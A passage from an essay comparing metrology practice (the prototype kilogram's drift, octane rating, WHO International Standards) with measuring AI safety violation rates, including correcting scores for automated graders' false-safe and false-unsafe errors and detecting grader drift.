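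On 15 April 1931 the CIPM adopted 20 °C as the reference temperature, unanimously and without discussion. Most countries already used it, many workshops were close to it, and it is a whole number in both Celsius and Fahrenheit (68 °F). Johansson had also found that his workers' body heat disturbed the gauges sooner at 62 °F. These are good practical reasons, but a bar's length at 20 °C is no truer than its length at 14 °C. The latest attempt to change the reference temperature, in the early 1990s, failed mainly because of the cost.

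### Fifty micrograms

The prototype kilogram was a cylinder of the same alloy, 39 mm high and 39 mm across. The General Conference had defined its mass as exactly 1 kg. Its surface collects dirt at up to about a microgram a year, so the CIPM specified that the definition applied just after BIPM had cleaned and washed the cylinder in a set way. The clean state was a reference condition, like 0 °C for the metre. The prototype lost 16.8 micrograms when BIPM washed it in 2014, for the first time in 22 years.

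BIPM rarely took the prototype kilogram out of its vault. After 1889 it carried out large rounds of comparisons with the copies in 1939–46, 1988–92 and 2014. By the early 1990s many copies had become heavier relative to the prototype, some by 50 micrograms (50 parts in a billion) or more over a century. Abbott, in *Redefined but Not Perfected*, points out that the same data could mean the prototype was losing mass.

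The design of the 2014 comparison shows why more weighing could not settle this. The balance held a set of six cylinders, and BIPM measured the difference in mass between each of the 15 possible pairs. It weighed each pair in the order ABABABA to cancel any steady drift in the balance, just as Clarke's order of readings cancelled the effect of a steadily warming room. BIPM then repeated the 15 measurements, moved every cylinder along one place and did all 30 again, for a total of 60. Two working standards were included in every set to link the sets. Repeated weighings agreed to about 0.4 micrograms.

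The whole campaign produced 840 equations, each of this form:

$$d_{ij} = m_i - m_j + \text{error}$$

If you add the same amount to every mass, none of the differences changes. Even 840 equations therefore have no unique solution, and BIPM had to add one more condition, which was that the clean prototype weighed exactly 1 kg. The same problem affects changes over time. All of these histories would produce the same observation, and the list could go on forever:

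| Real change in the prototype (micrograms) | Real change in a copy | Observed change, copy minus prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | +50 |
| −50 | 0 | +50 |
| −30 | +20 | +50 |
| −100 | −50 | +50 |

If every cylinder had lost 50 micrograms, comparing them would have shown no change. Having several copies helps somewhat, because if one cylinder's mass shifts relative to all the others, that cylinder is the most likely to have changed. But this inference fails if the others share a cause of change, such as their alloy, storage or cleaning.

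The divergence did not continue. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reported that the six official copies had changed by an average of only 1 microgram relative to the prototype since the previous round, whereas the old trend would have given about 10 micrograms. The result was reassuring about those two decades, but it did not show which cylinders had changed in the century before.

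### The drift BIPM missed

The 2014 campaign also uncovered an error that BIPM's routine checks had missed. While the prototype was in the vault, BIPM calibrated other countries' kilograms with ten working standards. Comparing these standards with one another showed only how much their masses differed. To calculate the masses themselves, according to BIPM's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015), staff had to assume that one or more of the standards had stayed the same. They picked the assumption that made the whole set look most stable.

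When BIPM finally compared the working standards with the prototype, it found that each had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms. Comparing the working standards with each other could reveal the 70-microgram difference between the least and most worn, but not the 18 micrograms that all of them had lost. The resulting error in BIPM's calibrations had reached 35 micrograms, five times the uncertainty BIPM had stated.

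National laboratories had already seen the effect without recognising it. BIPM's values for the two American kilograms, in micrograms relative to 1 kg, were:

| | 1999 | 2010 (K20) and 2011 (K4) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20 | −39 | +6 | +45 |
| K4 | −116 | −63 | +53 |
| K4 minus K20 | −77 | −69 | +8 |

NIST used K4 to check K20, and its own comparisons had shown nothing unusual. Kubarych and Abbott reasoned that the two cylinders must have gained almost the same amount of mass, and advised laboratories doing the most accurate work to have their standards recalibrated. But much of the apparent gain came from BIPM's calibrations in Paris. *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, from PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, gives corrections of about −4 micrograms for BIPM calibrations in 2003, growing roughly evenly to −35 in 2013. On that basis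 the correction for 2010 was about −26 micrograms, more than half of K20's apparent gain. Some of the rest was probably dirt, since nobody had cleaned K20 before BIPM weighed it. NIST's comparisons had been broadly correct in showing little change between K4 and K20.

The standards that BIPM had used most often had lost the most mass, which suggested wear. BIPM fitted four models to 546 comparisons and chose one that linked the loss to the number of weighings. That model fitted best if the wear began in 2004, when technicians had modified one of the balances. BIPM put the uncertainty of its corrected values at 3 micrograms, but this assumed that the chosen model was correct. When asked at the meeting about the uncertainty in the model itself, a BIPM scientist put it at 17 micrograms.

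None of this mattered to most users. CIPM (2015) noted that the smallest uncertainty any national laboratory claimed for calibrating a 1 kg weight was 28 micrograms, and asked laboratories to correct certificates where necessary.

BIPM now divides twelve working standards into three groups. It uses six for everyday work, three once a year to check those six, and three only every five years. If handling wears the standards down, the first group will drift away from the others. The method still assumes, as a BIPM presentation states, that a standard does not change when it is not in use.

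### Replacing the objects

A change shared by all the prototypes can be detected by comparing them with something of a different kind. For length, this was light. In 1892–93 Albert Michelson and Jean-René Benoît measured the prototype metre in wavelengths of red light from cadmium. In 1960 the General Conference redefined the metre as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of a particular orange light from krypton-86. Bar No. 27 then ceased to be the American standard, which it had been since 1893 according to *Weights and Measures Standards of the United States* (Judson, 1963). Since 1983 the metre has been the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

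This was possible because light in a vacuum always travels at the same speed, and an equation, distance equals speed times time, connects that speed to a length. A laboratory with a suitable laser and clock can produce a metre without access to the prototype.

Mass took longer because the equation is harder to use. NIST's *SI Kilogram* gives the present definition, which fixes the Planck constant h, a quantity from quantum physics, at 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is a kilogram square metre per second, so once h, the metre and the second are fixed, the kilogram is too. One way to get from h to an actual weight is the Kibble balance. The experimenter first balances the weight, mg, against the magnetic force on a coil carrying a current I, and then moves the coil through the same magnetic field at speed v and measures the voltage U that this generates. The strength of the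 field and the length of the wire are hard to measure, but they enter both steps in the same way and cancel:

$$mgv = UI$$

Quantum effects allow the experimenter to express a voltage as a frequency times h/2e, where e is the charge of the electron, and a resistance as h/e². The current is a second voltage divided by a resistance. Leaving out whole-number factors, this gives

$$UI = \frac{(f_1 h/2e)(f_2 h/2e)}{h/e^2} = \frac{h f_1 f_2}{4}, \qquad m = \frac{h f_1 f_2}{4gv}$$

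Everything on the right except h is a frequency, an acceleration or a speed, which the laboratory can measure with clocks and lasers. Other laboratories determine the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere and multiply it by the mass of one atom, which physicists can calculate from h. The two methods share so little apparatus that they are unlikely to have the same constant error.

Scientists had to measure the Planck constant, h, using the old kilogram before fixing its value, or the size of the kilogram would have changed abruptly. An international committee on mass therefore asked for at least three independent experiments that agreed and had uncertainties no larger than 50 parts in a billion, with at least one at 20 or less. For a kilogram, 20 parts in a billion is 20 micrograms, about fifty times the scatter of BIPM's weighings. The new methods were far less repeatable than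 comparing two cylinders, but they could detect a change common to all cylinders.

The kilogram's new definition took effect on 20 May 2019, but laboratories still do not realise it independently. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) shows that the 2021 results from Canada's Kibble balance and Germany's silicon sphere differed by 50 micrograms, as much as the prototypes diverged over a century. The stated uncertainties were only 11 and 14 micrograms. By 2024 the gap was 28 micrograms. Until such results agree better, everyone uses a consensus value. The average of three rounds of comparisons put the old prototype at 1 kg minus 14.9 micrograms, but a review limited the change from the previous value to 5 micrograms. Since 1 March 2026 the official value for the prototype has been 1 kg minus 12 micrograms, with an uncertainty of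 20 micrograms. BIPM's working standards, which are made of metal, still provide the common baseline for this calculation.

### References for AI without a constant

AI evaluators could agree on reference conditions close to normal use, as engineers did when they settled on 20 °C. The temperature of melting ice was easy to reproduce but far from workshop conditions. Testing a bare model with the randomness in its answers turned off has the same weakness if customers use the model with filters, standing instructions and some randomness.

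AI laboratories have an advantage over BIPM because they can confirm that a reference is unchanged. The weights of an openly released model are a file, and a checksum (a short code calculated from the file) will show whether any of it has changed. Suppose a laboratory stores three such models and measures violation rates of 2%, 4% and 7%, then gets 1%, 3% and 6% with the same prompts a year later. Comparing the models with one another, as BIPM did within its working set, would not reveal this shift because the differences between them are the same as before. But the laboratory knows that the models are unchanged, so if the shift is too large to be sampling error, the cause must be the grader or something else in the set-up. With three commercial models that their developers can update without notice, the laboratory could not rule out that all three had improved.

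The laboratory cannot determine from a stored file whether 2% or 1% is the better figure, though. A Kibble balance in Ottawa and a silicon sphere in Braunschweig should give the same kilogram because physics connects both to h, so a disagreement means that somebody has made an error. But no theory predicts that two laboratories will find the same violation rate if each writes its own test from the same safety policy. Statistics does predict agreement, within sampling error, if both draw prompts at random from the same pool and use the same grader, but people have to choose the pool and the grader.

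## Octane ratings and biological units: standards for quantities defined by a test

Unlike a bar's length, a model's violation rate is defined only for a particular test, with its own prompts and grader. It can still be a measurement, since metrologists have long worked with quantities like this. CCQM (2019), the committee that advises the CIPM on chemical and biological measurement, calls them *method-defined measurands*. A documented and widely accepted procedure defines each quantity, and only results from that procedure are comparable. Examples include hardness, enzyme activity and the crude fibre in food.

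CCQM accepts such a quantity for its official comparisons only if it has an internationally agreed procedure and a reference that stays stable over time without depending on one particular material. Moisture in grain fails because countries use different oven-drying methods and get different results. Protein in blood, as measured with antibody test kits, fails because the kits disagree and there is no agreed reference method. A violation rate from a developer's private test would fail for similar reasons.

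### Rating a fuel against two others

An octane number describes how well a fuel resists *knock*, which happens when the mixture of fuel and air in an engine ignites by itself. Knock resistance has no natural unit, so ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Research Octane Number of Spark-Ignition Engine Fuel* (2024) defines the scale with two pure liquids, assigning 0 to n-heptane, which knocks easily, and 100 to isooctane. A blend of the two has an octane number equal to its percentage of isooctane by volume, so a blend with 90% isooctane has an octane number of 90 by definition. Any laboratory can obtain both liquids at the required purity of 99.75%, so the scale does not depend on a single object in a vault.

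The standard engine has one cylinder of about 0.6 litres. Its operator can vary the compression ratio, or how tightly the piston squeezes the mixture of fuel and air, from 4:1 to 18:1 while the engine runs. At normal air pressure, the engine turns at 600 ± 6 revolutions a minute and takes in air at 52 ± 1 °C. ASTM also specifies the humidity, the oil, the coolant temperature and the spark plug.

To rate an unknown fuel, the operator finds the ratio of fuel to air at which it knocks hardest, then adjusts the compression until a meter shows a standard level of knock. Without changing the compression, the operator runs two reference blends, one that knocks harder than the sample and one that knocks less. Each blend also runs at the fuel-air ratio that makes it knock hardest. The operator then repeats the readings and averages them. If N₁ and N₂ are the octane numbers of the two blends, K₁ and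 K₂ their average knock readings, and Kₛ the sample's reading, the sample's octane number is

$$N = N_1 + (N_2 - N_1)\,\frac{K_1 - K_s}{K_1 - K_2}$$

Suppose the meter reads 58 for the 90 blend, 42 for the 92 blend and 52 for the sample. The sample's octane number is then 90 + 2 × 6/16, or 90.75. If the meter read 10% too high on all three fuels, the result would be the same, because the error cancels in the fraction.

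This cancellation can also hide a fault. An engine running too hot would still rate a blend of isooctane and heptane correctly, because it would be comparing the blend with others made of the same two liquids. ASTM therefore also requires operators to test check fuels that contain toluene and whose octane numbers many laboratories have established together. If an engine gives the wrong value for a check fuel, the operator may change the air temperature by up to 22 °C to correct the result, and must then use that temperature for every sample in the same octane range. Length laboratories cannot adjust their reference temperature this way, but in octane rating, agreement on the check fuels matters more than using exactly the same air temperature everywhere.

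### Two octane numbers for one fuel

ASTM (2024) also publishes a Motor method, which represents harder driving. It uses the same reference fuels and nearly the same engine, but the engine runs at 900 rpm and a heater brings the fuel-air mixture to 149 °C. Isooctane is 100 on both scales by definition, but most commercial fuels get a lower number on the Motor scale.

Hoth and Kolodziej (2023), in *Effects of Knock Intensity Measurement Technique and Fuel Chemical Composition*, list both numbers for a set of research gasolines. The first two columns of figures here are theirs, and the other two follow from them:

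| Fuel | Research | Motor | Average of the two | Octane index at K = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline G | 96.5 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 100.8 |
| Gasoline B | 95.8 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 97.2 |

G is slightly better on the Research scale and much worse on the Motor scale, and both results are correct. Gasoline B consists mostly of branched paraffins, a class of hydrocarbon that includes isooctane, while about a third of G is aromatics such as toluene. *The Chemical Origin of Fuel Octane Sensitivity* attributes the difference to the way paraffins ignite less readily as they get hotter over a certain temperature range. This effect is stronger under Motor conditions, and aromatics do not show it. Both reference fuels are paraffins, so an aromatic fuel has more difficulty matching them in the hotter Motor test. Similarly, an aluminium part cut to match a steel gauge block no longer matches it when the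 temperature changes.

American fuel pumps display the average of the two numbers. This is a convention, and an engine may behave more like one test than the other. Hoth and Kolodziej describe an index that allows for this:

$$OI = R - K(R - M)$$

R and M are the Research and Motor numbers, and K depends on the engine and how it is running. K = 0 gives the Research number, K = 1 the Motor number, and K = 0.5 the average shown on the pump. Reported values of K lay between 0 and 1 in the 1950s but between −0.6 and 0.2 by 2009. At K = −0.4, gasoline G is the better fuel, although the pump average puts it almost three points behind B. Even if every laboratory followed both methods perfectly and agreed on both numbers, drivers of modern cars could still choose the wrong fuel. A shared safety test could likewise lead every laboratory to the same ranking of AI models, but that ranking could be wrong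 for the way people now use the models.

Changing the instrument that detects knock can also change the ratings. The standard meter filters out the rapid pressure oscillations that modern engine researchers use to identify knock. When Hoth and Kolodziej measured those oscillations under otherwise standard Research conditions, the results matched the index best at K = −0.48 rather than at K = 0, which defines the Research number. With the same engine and fuels, the new detector was in effect measuring a different quantity.

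### A reference in an ampoule

Biologists often cannot make a reference from a recipe the way fuel laboratories can. *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines* (Knezevic, Mattiuzzo and colleagues, 2022) describes the early vaccine trials, in which each group measured antibodies with its own test. After 28 days the average level was 157 in the Oxford trial, 657 in one group of the CanSino trial and 5,382 in one group of the Gamaleya trial. Nobody could say which vaccine had produced the strongest response. Even within the Oxford trial, two tests of how well blood serum blocked the virus gave averages of 218 and 51 on the same day.

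Blood contains a mixture of antibodies, and equal weights of them can differ in their ability to block the virus, so weighing them would not have solved the problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) instead assigns units to a batch of biological material. For COVID-19 antibodies, it used plasma from 11 recovered patients (WHO, 2020) and declared that each ampoule contained 250 *International Units* (IU) of blocking activity. The number is arbitrary, but once it is fixed, a laboratory can test a patient's serum alongside the standard and report how many units the serum contains.

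A later study of a different standard shows how much this helps. In December 2020 WHO established a standard for the virus's genetic material, RNA, which laboratories detect with PCR and similar tests. By 2023 more than 400 users had received over 1,800 vials, and stocks were running low. Bentley, Le Duff and colleagues (2023) sent coded samples to laboratories for their *Collaborative Study for the Establishment of the Second WHO International Standard*. The samples included the old standard, a proposed replacement and several variants of the virus. Twenty-two laboratories in 11 countries returned results from 34 methods. All the laboratories ran three independent tests, and all but two tested the samples at a series of dilutions.

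Two of these laboratories illustrate the calculation. For the Alpha variant, one measured 10.2 million copies of the RNA per millilitre and the other 1.07 million. For the old standard, the first measured 138 million and the second 25.1 million. The standard's assigned value was 50.1 million IU per millilitre, so the results for the Alpha sample become:

$$\frac{10.2}{138} \times 50.1 \approx 3.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.07}{25.1} \times 50.1 \approx 2.1$$

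in millions of IU per millilitre. The two laboratories had differed by a factor of 9.5, and now they differ by a factor of 1.7.

Bentley and colleagues described the spread across all the methods with the geometric coefficient of variation, (10ˢ − 1) × 100%, where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the results. A spread of 268% means that a result one standard deviation above the average is 3.68 times the average.

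| Sample | Laboratories' own figures | Relative to the old standard | Relative to the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha variant | 268% | 65% | 35% |
| Delta variant | 383% | 51% | 47% |
| Omicron BA.1, treated with acid and heat | 347% | 51% | 57% |
| Omicron BA.1, treated with formaldehyde | 362% | 370% | 351% |

The improvement in the first three rows is real but somewhat overstated. Bentley and colleagues removed outliers from the relative results but not from the laboratories' own figures. For the Alpha sample, including the three outliers raises the spread of the relative results from 65% to about 84%. The laboratories' own figures also mix different units, because many of the tests do not count copies. Among the methods that reported copies or IU, the spread for the Alpha sample fell from 146% to 21%, so the standard did more than convert units.

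The replacement is calibrated against the old standard while some of the old stock remains, much as test developers link a revised exam to the previous version. The replacement's measured strength was about 60 million IU per millilitre. Bentley and colleagues proposed a rounded value equivalent to 63 million, which makes the unit about 5% smaller. This change is small compared with the differences between laboratories, but the error would build up if every replacement were rounded in the same direction. They also kept the original strain of the virus to keep the unit the same, although Omicron had dominated since early 2022. They used the variant samples to check that an old strain could still serve as a reference for newer ones.

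### Parallelism

A sample's strength relative to the reference is a single number only if it is the same at every dilution. Suppose a test's response to the reference at concentration c follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$y = a + b\log c$$

If the sample behaves like the reference but is ρ times as strong, its response at the same dilution is

$$y = a + b\log(\rho c) = (a + b\log\rho) + b\log c$$

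This is a parallel line, shifted by b log ρ. If the sample's line has a different slope, the distance between the lines changes with the dilution, so there is no single ρ.

Bentley and colleagues did not calculate a relative strength when the ratio of the slopes was below 0.80 or above 1.25, and they rejected all of one laboratory's results partly for this reason. The rule is fairly lenient, because at a slope ratio of 1.25 the apparent strength changes by a factor of 5.6 between the strongest and weakest of four tenfold dilutions. The reported value is therefore a kind of average.

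In AI testing, prompt difficulty could correspond to concentration. Suppose a reference model violates a safety policy on 1% of easy prompts, 4% of moderate ones and 20% of hard ones. If model A's rates are 0.5%, 2% and 10%, it violates the policy half as often as the reference at every level, so a single ratio describes it well. If model B's rates are 0.2%, 4% and 40%, its ratio to the reference rises from 0.2 to 2. A single figure for B would depend mainly on how many hard prompts the test contained, so the tester should report each level separately. Ratios of violation rates are also unsuitable when the rates are high, because no model can violate the policy twice as often as one that does so 60% of the time. Comparing odds (violations divided by safe responses) would avoid that limit, but B's line would still not be parallel to the reference's.

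### Commutability

The formaldehyde-treated sample failed for a different reason: it was probably not *commutable*. A reference is commutable if it responds to different testing methods in the same way as real samples do, so that dividing by the reference's result removes the differences between methods. Formaldehyde binds RNA and protein together, which can interfere with copying the RNA, and the interference varies between methods. Bentley and colleagues think this is the likely cause of the failure. The same variant gave much more consistent results after treatment with acid and heat, so the variant itself was probably not the cause. But the two samples were also stored in different liquids, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of formaldehyde.

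Choosing the formaldehyde-treated material as the WHO reference could have made the methods' results agree less. Among the methods that reported copies or IU, the two with the lowest and highest readings for that material differed by a factor of only 2.6 on the Alpha sample. Dividing each method's Alpha result by its reading for the formaldehyde-treated material would have increased that difference to a factor of 240.

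The successful samples do not establish whether the standard is commutable with patients' samples, because all the variant samples were inactivated laboratory stocks of the virus, whereas clinical laboratories test swabs from patients. The antibody standard is also limited because one kind of antibody test cannot replace another. Knezevic and colleagues report that an earlier reference plasma, measured against the WHO standard, had 1,300 units per millilitre for blocking the virus but only 476 for binding to the virus's spike protein. They warn against setting a protective threshold in IU with a test that does not measure the relevant antibodies.

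An AI reference model could fail in the same way as the formaldehyde-treated sample. Suppose it either refuses in one standard sentence or complies completely, so a strict grader and a lenient one both give it a violation rate of 2%. An ordinary model often refuses but includes some useful details, and the strict grader gives it 8% while the lenient one gives it 3%. Dividing by the reference model's rate turns these scores into 4 and 1.5, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A reference that also gave partial answers might have corrected the difference, if the graders treated its partial answers like those of other models.

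Laboratories could check this before adopting a reference model for a benchmark such as AILuminate, which grades systems against reference models. They would have several graders score the candidate and a varied group of ordinary models, then see whether dividing by the candidate's score makes the graders' results for each model agree more closely. They would need to repeat the check as new models appeared, because newer models might refuse requests in a style that the reference doesn't match.

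## Correcting safety scores when the automated grader changes

A tester who saves a model's responses can grade them again a year later, and any change in the score must come from the grader because the responses are identical. The grader is the part of an AI test most like temperature in a length measurement, because testers can measure its effect on fixed material and then correct for some of it. They will often need to make this correction, because many graders are commercial language models that their suppliers update and withdraw. Ayyagari (2026) planned to compare two versions of a Gemini grader in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, but Google's cloud platform dropped the older version during the study.

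### Two kinds of error

The *false-safe rate*, m, is the share of violating responses that a grader passes as safe. The *false-unsafe rate*, f, is the share of safe responses that it marks as violating. Suppose a model's true violation rate is 3%, so that 30 of its 1,000 responses violate the policy and 970 do not. Two graders might then produce these results:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
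| False-safe rate, m | 10% | 5% |
| False-unsafe rate, f | 2% | 5% |
| Violations caught, out of 30 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Safe responses marked as violating, out of 970 | 19.4 | 48.5 |
| Reported violation rate | 4.6% | 7.7% |

If a laboratory replaced grader A with grader B, which catches more of the real violations, the model's reported violation rate would rise by two-thirds.

If p is the true violation rate and q the reported one, then

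$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

The first term is the violations that the grader catches, and the second is the safe responses that it marks by mistake. Collecting the terms in p gives q = f + p(1 − m − f), and therefore

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

For grader A this is (4.64 − 2)/0.88, and for grader B it is (7.7 − 5)/0.90, both of which equal 3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

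A grader reports too high a rate whenever the true rate p is below f/(m + f), which is one in six for A. Most violation rates that developers would want to publish are well below that, so false alarms usually distort the reported rate more than missed violations do. At a true rate of 30%, A would report 28.4%, which is slightly too low.

Grading two models with the same grader removes only part of the error. The false alarms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but the measured difference is still only 1 − m − f times the true one. If two models had true rates of 3% and 6%, grader B would score them 7.7% and 10.4%, so the second would look about a third worse than the first instead of twice as bad. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) shows how much the grader can affect a measured difference, in a test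 of an added prompt meant to make medical answers safer. On the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the prompt lowered the unsafe rate by 24.7 percentage points according to GPT-5.4-nano and by 13.1 according to Claude Sonnet 5.

### A frozen set of labelled responses

To use the formula, a laboratory has to know both error rates for both graders. It can find them as follows:

1. Save responses from a range of models, have experts label each one as safe or violating, and then leave the set unchanged.
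2. Run the old and new graders on the whole set before the old one becomes unavailable.
3. For each grader, count the violating responses it passed and the safe ones it marked, and divide by the number of each kind.
4. Correct each published score with the error rates of the grader that produced it.
5. Add the uncertainty in the error rates to the uncertainty from sampling.

The last step can change the conclusion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected score. With violations as the thing to detect, it becomes

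$$\frac{1}{(1-m-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,m(1-m)}{n_v} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_s}\right]$$

Here n is the number of responses in the test, and n_v and n_s are the numbers of violating and safe responses in the frozen set. Suppose grader A grades 10,000 test responses, and the frozen set has 200 responses of each kind. The corrected score is 3% with a standard error of 1.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.2%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-unsafe rate, which is estimated from four mistakes among 200 safe responses.

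Having A grade another 10,000 responses would hardly reduce the uncertainty because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, more automated grading can't remove the uncertainty in the human-labelled set. Choosing different responses for the experts to label would help more. A rule from Lee and colleagues suggests labelling about nine safe responses for every violating one in this example. Using 360 safe responses and 40 violating ones lowers the standard error to 0.86 points with the same 400 labels. Reducing it to 0.43 points would take about 2,000 safe responses and 200 violating ones.

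The share of marked responses that experts confirm depends on the model's true violation rate, so the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by that share does not carry over from one model to another. Experts would confirm 58% of A's marks on a model with a true rate of 3%, but only 18% on one with a rate of 0.5%. Applying the 58% to the second model would give almost three times its true rate. The formula avoids this problem as long as m and f stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares the formula with a method that calibrates a grader's numerical scores. The calibration method needed fewer labels when the labelled set and the test had the same mix of good and bad answers, but the formula was more robust when the mixes differed. The mixes will usually differ in safety testing, because a frozen set with only 3% violations would need to be very large to give a useful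 false-safe rate.

### Catching an unannounced change

The same frozen set can serve as a *check standard*, an object that a laboratory measures repeatedly to see whether its instrument has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a company that continuously grades its AI product. After every few new responses, the grader also scored a stored response that people had already rated. If the gap between the grader's scores and the human ratings on these stored responses shifts, the grader has changed, whether or not the product has.

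Li ran 60 simulations of 1,200 responses each and replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader after the first 300. The new grader was slightly more lenient, raising most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 stored responses and a check at every fifth position, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs, typically about 500 responses later. With 50 stored responses and a check at every twentieth position, it detected the replacement in only four runs. Because this setup also had a quarter as many checks, the result does not show that the smaller set alone caused the failures. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the setup with the larger set and more frequent checks detected the replacement in 50 of 60 runs.

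A laboratory also has to avoid false alarms. Li found that an ordinary 5% significance test, repeated after every check, raised an alarm in 75% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. This happens because each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. Li's own test limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole series, and its false-alarm rate was 3%.

Individual scores changed much more than the averages did. When Li told the original grader to be stricter and choose the lower score if in doubt, the average helpfulness score fell by 0.15, but only 45% of the individual scores stayed the same. The correction formula is likewise limited to totals and can't identify which of the model's responses the grader got wrong.

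### Repeating the same grading

Graders also give different verdicts when they grade the same answer again. Testers usually set the grader's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. In a test with just 29 questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that this reduced the rate of disagreement between repeated verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

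Ayyagari ran a much larger test, in which four graders compared answers from ten models with a baseline model's answers to 500 prompts. Each grader did this ten times at temperature zero. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On another benchmark, the chance was 9.7% for Sonnet 4.5. Most of these changes cancelled out in the totals, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it.

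Replacing the grader changed the rankings more than rerunning it did. Two runs of Sonnet 4.5 typically ranked about two of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, differed on about five pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 differed on about 13. These benchmarks measure the general quality of answers, so the figures may not apply to safety tests. Still, they suggest that a laboratory should run each grader on its frozen set several times before attributing a small difference to an update.

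A repeatable grader can still have a large constant error. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had four graders score 18 simulated counselling sessions three times each, and compared the results with ratings from 15 experts. All four graders rated overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the experts on a five-point scale, and the graders with the most repeatable scores were not necessarily the closest to the experts. The error also varied between measures. Claude Opus 4.8 rated overall quality 1.2 points higher than the experts but was within 0.1 of them on partnership with the client, so subtracting one offset from all its scores would have made some of them less accurate.

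### When violations are rare

Suppose a model's true violation rate is 0.1%. Grader A would mark 209 of 10,000 responses as unsafe, of which nine would be real violations. If the frozen set gave a false-unsafe rate of 2.5% instead of the correct 2%, the formula would produce a violation rate of about −0.5%. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at zero, which avoids an impossible answer but does not make the estimate more informative. When violations are this rare, it would be better for experts to read all 209 marked responses. They would find the nine violations, and the laboratory would need the false-safe rate only to estimate how many the grader had missed, which here is about one.

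A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a correction will work. If the true violation rate is 3%, a grader that passes everything is 97% accurate. But its false-safe rate is 100% and its false-unsafe rate is zero, so the formula's denominator, 1 − m − f, is zero and the corrected rate is undefined.

Experts could also skip the automated grader and grade a random sample of the model's responses themselves. Lee and colleagues work out when the same number of expert labels is more useful for calibrating a grader, which can then mark an unlimited number of responses. If the grader's two error rates are equal and the model violates the policy 3% of the time, calibration is more useful only when both error rates are below about 2.7%. They tested seven graders on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and none met the corresponding condition,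 although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. This comparison somewhat understates the value of calibration, because a laboratory can use one frozen set for many models, while a random sample of one model's responses can score only that model. But reusing the set works only if the grader has the same error rates on every model.

### When the experts disagree

The correction treats the experts' labels as the truth. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of clinical reviewers whether errors inserted into 117 medical answers would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 81 of the answers (69%).

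Even a small error by the experts can matter when violations are rare. Suppose they find all 30 violations in the earlier example but also wrongly label 2% of the 970 safe responses as violating. Grader A correctly passes nearly all of those 19 responses, but the laboratory counts each pass as a missed violation. A's false-safe rate therefore appears to be about 45% instead of 10%, and the corrected violation rate is 4.9% instead of 3%. The correction reproduces the rate in the experts' labels, including their mistakes. A laboratory that hires a new panel therefore needs to compare it with the old one, just as it would compare two graders.

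*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes one company's weekly check of its automated grader, which allows for disagreement among experts. At least three people rate about 300 new explanations of why a service recommended something, and the grader passes if its agreement with the panel falls within the range expected of the human raters. This avoids penalizing the grader for difficult material, but a vague policy also makes people disagree, which would make it easier for a poor grader to pass.

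### When errors differ between models

Using the same error rates for every model is like using a single expansion coefficient for two metals. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, saved six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 different instructions. In one version, the instructions called the grader a "senior AI safety evaluator", and in another a "seasoned content safety specialist". Both asked it to check each response claim by claim against the same definition of harm. The harmful-response rates were:

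| Tested model | "Senior evaluator" | "Seasoned specialist" | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 33.3% | 18.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 21.1% | 13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 18.7% | 12.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 12.1% | 8.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 |

Kimi and GPT-4.1 have equal scores in the first column, but in the second they score 12.1% and 5.2%. If the grader had the same error rates for both models, their equal scores in the first column would imply equal true rates, and their scores in the second column would also be equal apart from chance. Across all 12 versions, GPT-4.1's score stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%, while Kimi's ranged from 3.9% to 17.7%.

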